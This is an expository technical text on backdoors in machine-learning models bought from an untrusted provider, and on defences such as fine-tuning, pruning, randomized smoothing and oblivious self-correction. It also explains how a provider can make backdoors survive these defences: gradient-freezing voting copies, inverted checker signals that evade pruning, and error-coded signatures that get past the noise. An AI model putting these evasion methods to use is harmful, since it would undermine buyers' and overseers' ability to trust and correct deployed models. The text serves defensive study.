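A buyer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one, but no known method does so reliably for large image classifiers. Some backdoors survive further training unchanged. Adding random noise to each input stops backdoors triggered by small changes to the input, although the model's answer may still be wrong. A method called oblivious defence works against any backdoor, but only if the correct labels follow a simple mathematical rule.

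The remedy also has to require much less labelled data and computing power than training a new model. A buyer with enough of both can discard the provider's model and train a new one, but then there was no reason to hire the provider.

### Further training by the buyer

The buyer could fine-tune the delivered model on clean data, hoping to disrupt the backdoor in far fewer steps of gradient descent than it would take to train a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this in 2022 and found that most natural versions of their signature backdoor would survive.

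Gradient descent changes a weight only if a slight change to that weight would alter the loss. On an ordinary input, the signature checker finds no valid signature, and the ReLU or threshold unit at its end outputs zero. Slightly changing a weight inside the checker leaves that output at zero, so the weight's gradient is zero. Fine-tuning can therefore improve the rest of the network while the checker stays as the provider built it. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples has the same weakness, because PGD would have to find a valid signature before the checker responded.

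Goldwasser and colleagues then proved a more general result. Anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answer on every input but gradient descent cannot change any of its weights. The construction has three steps:

1. Make three copies of the network and feed the same input to each.
2. Let each copy vote 0 or 1.
3. Add a final unit that outputs 1 if the votes add up to at least 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

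The copies are identical, so the votes always add up to 0 or 3. Changing one weight in one copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two still outvote it. A small change to the threshold, such as from 1.5 to 1.6, or to the weight of any vote also has no effect, because every total stays on the same side of the threshold. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight separately, so every entry is zero. The new network is about three times the size of the original and has one more layer.

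The theorem covers any loss that depends only on the network's outputs, but not every way of changing the weights. Weight decay, for example, shrinks weights regardless of the outputs, and random noise added to all the weights could change two votes at once. The buyer could also notice that the training loss never changes, remove the voting unit and fine-tune one of the copies. That would restore ordinary training, but a signature checker inside the copy would still have zero gradients.

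Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive gradient descent. In the random-features network, retraining only the output weights does not neutralise the backdoor. The buyer could replace the hidden weights with fresh random numbers, but would then have to relearn the output weights, which is all the training that network involves.

### What fine-tuning achieves in practice

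The earlier tests by Choudhary and colleagues showed that fine-tuning alone removes some backdoors but not others. Fine-pruning first removes weights that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest, on the theory that the backdoor is in parts of the network that ordinary inputs do not use. Eggen and colleagues tried both fine-pruning and adding random noise to the weights on their own backdoor. They report that neither treatment removed it without making the model unusable. The fine-pruning result is plausible because their attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. The weights involved are active on clean images, and removing them would damage the classifier.

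Pruning should work better against a simple signature checker, because the checker's output unit is inactive on all clean inputs. But a provider who expected pruning could reverse the signal, so that the unit outputs 1 on clean inputs and 0 on signed ones. The unit would then look like one of the most active in the network.

### Randomized smoothing

The buyer can also leave the weights alone and change how the model is run. In randomized smoothing, the buyer makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate to each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label.

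Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the most common label to a noisy copy with probability p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same at every input within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

as Alam and Saalmann explain. The distance is in the ℓ2 norm. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

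The formula assumes the worst case, in which the model's two labels meet at a flat boundary. The label's share of the noisy copies can fall no faster with any other boundary. With p = 0.9, the input is 1.28 standard deviations of noise from the flat boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an attacker moves the input 0.3 towards the boundary, the distance shrinks by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations, to 0.68, and the label's share falls to about 75%. The attacker would have to move the input 0.64 to bring the share down to 50%.

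The buyer cannot calculate p exactly and has to estimate it from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the buyer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87, which lowers the radius to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 agree, the radius at that confidence is only about 1.2. If all of 10,000 copies agreed, it would be about 1.6, so large radii require many more copies.

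Triggering a 512-bit signature backdoor changes a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 0.09, well within a radius of 0.64. With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.58 is enough to cover that change. The noise also scrambles the lowest bits, so a valid signature would almost never reach the checker. The buyer gets this protection without knowing that the checker exists.

The same radius doesn't cover the usual ℓ∞ budget, which allows changes of length 1.7. Covering it with σ = 0.5 would require p to exceed 0.9997. More noise increases σ but usually brings p closer to 0.5, which reduces both accuracy and the radius. The noise is also much larger than the changes it protects against. In a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64. A buyer who plans to use smoothing should therefore order a model that can classify very noisy pictures.

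### Stable answers can still be wrong

The radius formula holds for every function, including one that a malicious provider designed. The buyer can therefore know that the smoothed answer is stable without trusting the model. But the formula does not guarantee that the stable answer is correct.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a tax authority that hires an outside firm to build a fraud detector. The firm could sell tax evaders a secret way to get a fraudulent return approved by rewriting an address, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". It could also build in a secret whitelist of people whose returns the model always approves.

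Smoothing can stop the address trick if the change is small and the model usually gives the right answer on noisy copies of the return. But it cannot stop the whitelist if the firm has corrupted the model's answers throughout the region where noisy copies of a favoured person's return fall. The smoothed model would then approve that return as consistently as an honest model would reject it. A few such regions would hardly affect the average accuracy the tax authority can measure.

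The provider may not need to tamper with training. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which an attacker defeated smoothing by poisoning an honest trainer's data.

A deterministic certificate has the same limit. Smoothing, unlike a verifier, works with any model the buyer can query. However, its certificate applies only to the smoothed model, has a small chance of being wrong and takes many queries to compute.

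### Smoothing a model that outputs a number

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a version of smoothing for regression, in which the model h outputs a number between −1 and 1 instead of a label. The buyer averages the outputs on noisy copies. Write h̃(x) for the average that infinitely many copies would give. For any two inputs x and y,

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (3.84 / σ) · ‖x − y‖,

where 3.84 is a rounded value of e√2. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.05 can move the output by at most about 0.38. Like the radius formula for classifiers, this limit needs no assumption about the model.

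Showing that h̃ is still accurate requires assumptions about the task. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over some region, and the true answer changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then smoothing increases the average error by at most

2Lσ√d,

where d is the number of coordinates. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, so the true answer at a noisy copy can differ from the answer at the original by about L times that. The factor of 2 allows for noise that carries inputs near the edge out of the region.

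Increasing σ strengthens the stability guarantee but weakens the accuracy guarantee. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, the true answer can vary by at most L√d over all possible inputs. With σ = 0.5, the bound on the extra error is also L√d, so it is uninformative. Reducing σ to 0.05 cuts the bound to a tenth of that, but the stability formula then allows an input change of length 0.05 to move the output by up to 3.84, more than the output's whole range. The actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller than the bound, and the buyer can measure it on held-out data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the experiments of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter as evidence that several ordinary networks remain accurate after smoothing.

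The number of queries depends on the precision the buyer wants, not on the size of the input or the network. Under the bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use, about 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 106,000 copies for every answer.

### How a provider can get around the noise

Smoothing protects the buyer only if the backdoor needs a smaller change than the noise can cover. A provider who knows σ can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, or one that changes fewer coordinates by larger amounts. For example, raising four colour values from zero to their maximum affects at most four pixels, but it is a change of length 2, well beyond a radius of 0.64.

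Goldwasser and colleagues note that a provider can also protect the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the checker can read it despite the noise. The marks that carry the signature can be fainter in a larger picture, because each bit can be spread over more colour values. A CIFAR-10 picture has six colour values for each bit of a 512-bit signature. Averaging six values reduces noise of 0.5 to about 0.2, so the marks would have to be roughly that strong, or 50 steps out of 255, and a person would probably notice them. An ImageNet picture has 294 values for each bit. Averaging those reduces the noise to about 0.03, or 7 steps out of 255, and marks of that strength are much easier to hide.

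In the extreme case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor also makes the model useless on clean inputs. This can happen with the random-features network. For an input with 3,072 coordinates, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves each hidden unit through about 28 full cycles. The labels of the noisy copies would then be almost random, so p would be close to 0.5 and the radius close to zero.

The buyer can keep the noise level σ secret or choose it after delivery, but the provider can still guess its plausible range, because too much noise would ruin the model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore advise using smoothing with caution and do not claim complete immunity.

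### Correcting a model with its own answers

Smoothing queries the model close to the input, where a provider can corrupt every answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query it at random points spread over all the data. They call their method oblivious because it treats honest and backdoored models the same way. The researcher Or Zamir compared the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them.

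The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 64, and uses the program to compute three results modulo 100: 20 + 64 = 84, 30 − 64 = 66, and 84 + 66 = 50. The random number cancels out, so the final result is the answer to the original sum. Each result is wrong with probability 15%, so the whole calculation fails at most 45% of the time. The user can repeat it with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

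The same trick works for polynomials, as Alam and Saalmann show. Let the true function f be a polynomial of degree k in several variables, with all arithmetic modulo a prime number. The provider's model is right on most inputs but may be wrong on the input x* that the buyer cares about. The buyer does the following:

1. Choose a random direction b.
2. Query the model at x* + b, x* + 2b and so on, up to x* + (k + 1)b.
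3. Find the polynomial of degree k in one variable t that passes through these k + 1 answers.
4. Evaluate that polynomial at t = 0, which corresponds to x*.

For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁ modulo 11, which has degree 2. The buyer wants its value at (3, 4), which is 15 ≡ 4 (mod 11), but the provider has made the model output 9 there. The buyer picks the direction (2, 5) and queries three points.

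| t | Point queried | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 9) | 6 |
| 2 | (7, 3) | 6 |
| 3 | (9, 8) | 4 |

A polynomial p of degree 2 always satisfies p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3). Here that gives 18 − 18 + 4 = 4, the correct value. The buyer never queried the model at (3, 4), so the planted answer had no effect.

The method works because each queried point, on its own, is equally likely to be any input. The provider cannot make the queries land on corrupted inputs without corrupting a large share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. If the model is wrong on at most 1 in 3(k + 1) inputs, or 1 in 9 for degree 2, all the answers in a run are right with probability at least 2/3. After 101 runs, the chance that the correct value lacks a majority is below 0.4%.

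The correction also takes far fewer queries than learning f from scratch. A polynomial of degree 2 in 1,000 variables has about 500,000 coefficients, but each run of the correction needs only three queries.

### From exact arithmetic to measured data

Real data usually consists of decimal numbers within some range, so the buyer cannot simply wrap around at a prime. A line through x* soon leaves the range, and evenly spaced points along it do not look like typical inputs. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, for example, almost all the volume lies close to the surface. A point chosen uniformly at random on a line from the centre to the surface has a probability of 1/2 of falling in the inner half, but a random point in the ball has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of being that close to the centre. A provider could therefore corrupt the inner region without measurable loss of accuracy.

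Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solved this by choosing the points unevenly. The points all lie on one line through x*, but each has the same distribution as a random input. For a linear function, the buyer queries two such points, extends the straight line through the answers back to x*, repeats this with new points and takes the median of the results. The buyer needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of variables. Learning the function from scratch would take at least about as many examples as there are variables.

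The method's weakness is that it magnifies small errors. In high dimensions the two points tend to lie close together near the edge of the range, far from x*, so a slight error in either answer tilts the line and causes a much larger error at x*. With n variables, the proof requires the model's error on most inputs to be about 20n times smaller than the error the buyer will accept at x*. The provider can still choose where the answer falls within that accepted error, so if a bank approves loans above a certain score, the provider could tip borderline cases.

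A modified version limits this power when the errors in the true labels are harmless random noise. The buyer compares the model's answers with some correctly labelled examples, estimates the bias the provider may have introduced, and subtracts it. The provider can still make the result more variable but cannot push its average up or down for a chosen applicant.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also showed how to clean a whole model at once when the inputs are yes-or-no answers. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities. A parity depends only on whether the number of "yes" answers in some group of inputs is odd or even. Their method applies when the weight of every parity in the true function is either zero or at least τ. The buyer queries the provider's model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. Every sufficiently accurate model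 leads to the same list of parities, so the provider has almost no influence on the final model.

This covers functions such as short decision trees, which reach a decision after a few yes-or-no questions. Researchers believe some of these functions are too hard for any fast algorithm to learn from random examples alone, so even a suspect model can save the buyer a lot of work.

However, the accuracy requirements are severe. The table applies the published proofs to a task with 1,000 inputs. The figures for trees assume the smallest weights that a tree of that depth can have.

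| True rule | Accuracy the proof requires of the provider's model |
|---|---|
| Linear function | on most inputs, an error 20,000 times smaller than the buyer will accept |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | on most inputs, an error about 410 billion times smaller |
| Decision tree with 3 questions | wrong on at most 1 input in 2,304 |
| Decision tree with 10 questions | wrong on at most 1 input in 38 million |

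Better proofs might relax these numbers, but some loss is unavoidable for polynomials. On a 1,000-dimensional unit ball, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the centre, the functions 0 and 1 − ‖x‖² differ by about 0.002 at a typical point but by 1 at the centre. A model that always answers 0 is nearly right at most points whichever function is the true one, so the buyer cannot learn the correct value at the centre from any number of queries to it.

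### What the defence promises

Oblivious defence guarantees nearly the same result whichever accurate model the provider delivers, but it does not guarantee the correct answer on every input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare the result with a reference model, or a distribution of such models, that depends only on the true data. If the buyer would trust the reference, they can also trust the cleaned result, because the provider had almost no influence on it. This protects against the secret whitelist as well as the altered address.

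The guarantee depends on the model being accurate and the data having the required structure. The buyer can check accuracy on held-out examples. The buyer usually assumes the structure, although tests exist for some cases.

The defence removes the provider's ability to exploit the backdoor, but it does not supply the robustness the buyer ordered, because the cleaned model can still have natural adversarial examples. If the true rule is linear, the cleaned model is close to that linear function, and an attacker can move its score by making many small changes to the input.

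### Why this does not yet work for photographs

To use oblivious defence on photographs, the buyer would need a way to turn one photograph into several others, each looking like a random photograph from the data set. The buyer would also need a rule for calculating the first photograph's label from the labels of the others. Nobody has found such a rule. Points on a random line through a photograph of a cat mostly look like noise, and the buyer can't judge a model's answers on noise from its accuracy on real photographs.

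The theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known set, such as all strings of bits or a solid region without dents. Photographs, by contrast, occupy a tiny, irregular part of the space of possible pictures. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether common kinds of real data have a suitable structure, and Alam and Saalmann list a similar open question about natural language. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also suggest that a defence might do better by reading the model's weights, which their methods never use.

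### When no cheap defence exists

The defence needs some structure in the data. If each input's label is chosen by an independent coin flip, the labels of a million inputs give no information about the next label, so a query to the model is no more useful than one labelled example. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that for such data, any defence that only queries the model needs about as many queries and examples in total as learning from scratch needs examples. An earlier theorem by Feldman (2009) leads to a similar conclusion for methods that must work on every possible distribution of inputs.

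Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied a different version of the problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe it, the attacker in that version chooses the data and the true labels, but the input that the defender must label is random. In oblivious defence, by contrast, the data is honest and the attacker chooses the input. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the defender can read the model's weights but has no correctly labelled data, and must recover the true function's answer. They proved that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others. They also used obfuscation to show that reading the weights does not always give the defender an advantage over learning from scratch.

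Where a defence exists that needs few resources, it can help the buyer spot attacks as they happen, even if the backdoor is undetectable. The buyer can compare the provider's answer to each input with the cleaned answer, and the two will usually differ on a backdoored input. This is consistent with the proofs of undetectability, which concern a buyer who tests the model without the key and so cannot produce a backdoored input. Once someone uses the key, the buyer receives such an input. The answers can also differ when there is no attack, because an honest model makes mistakes too.
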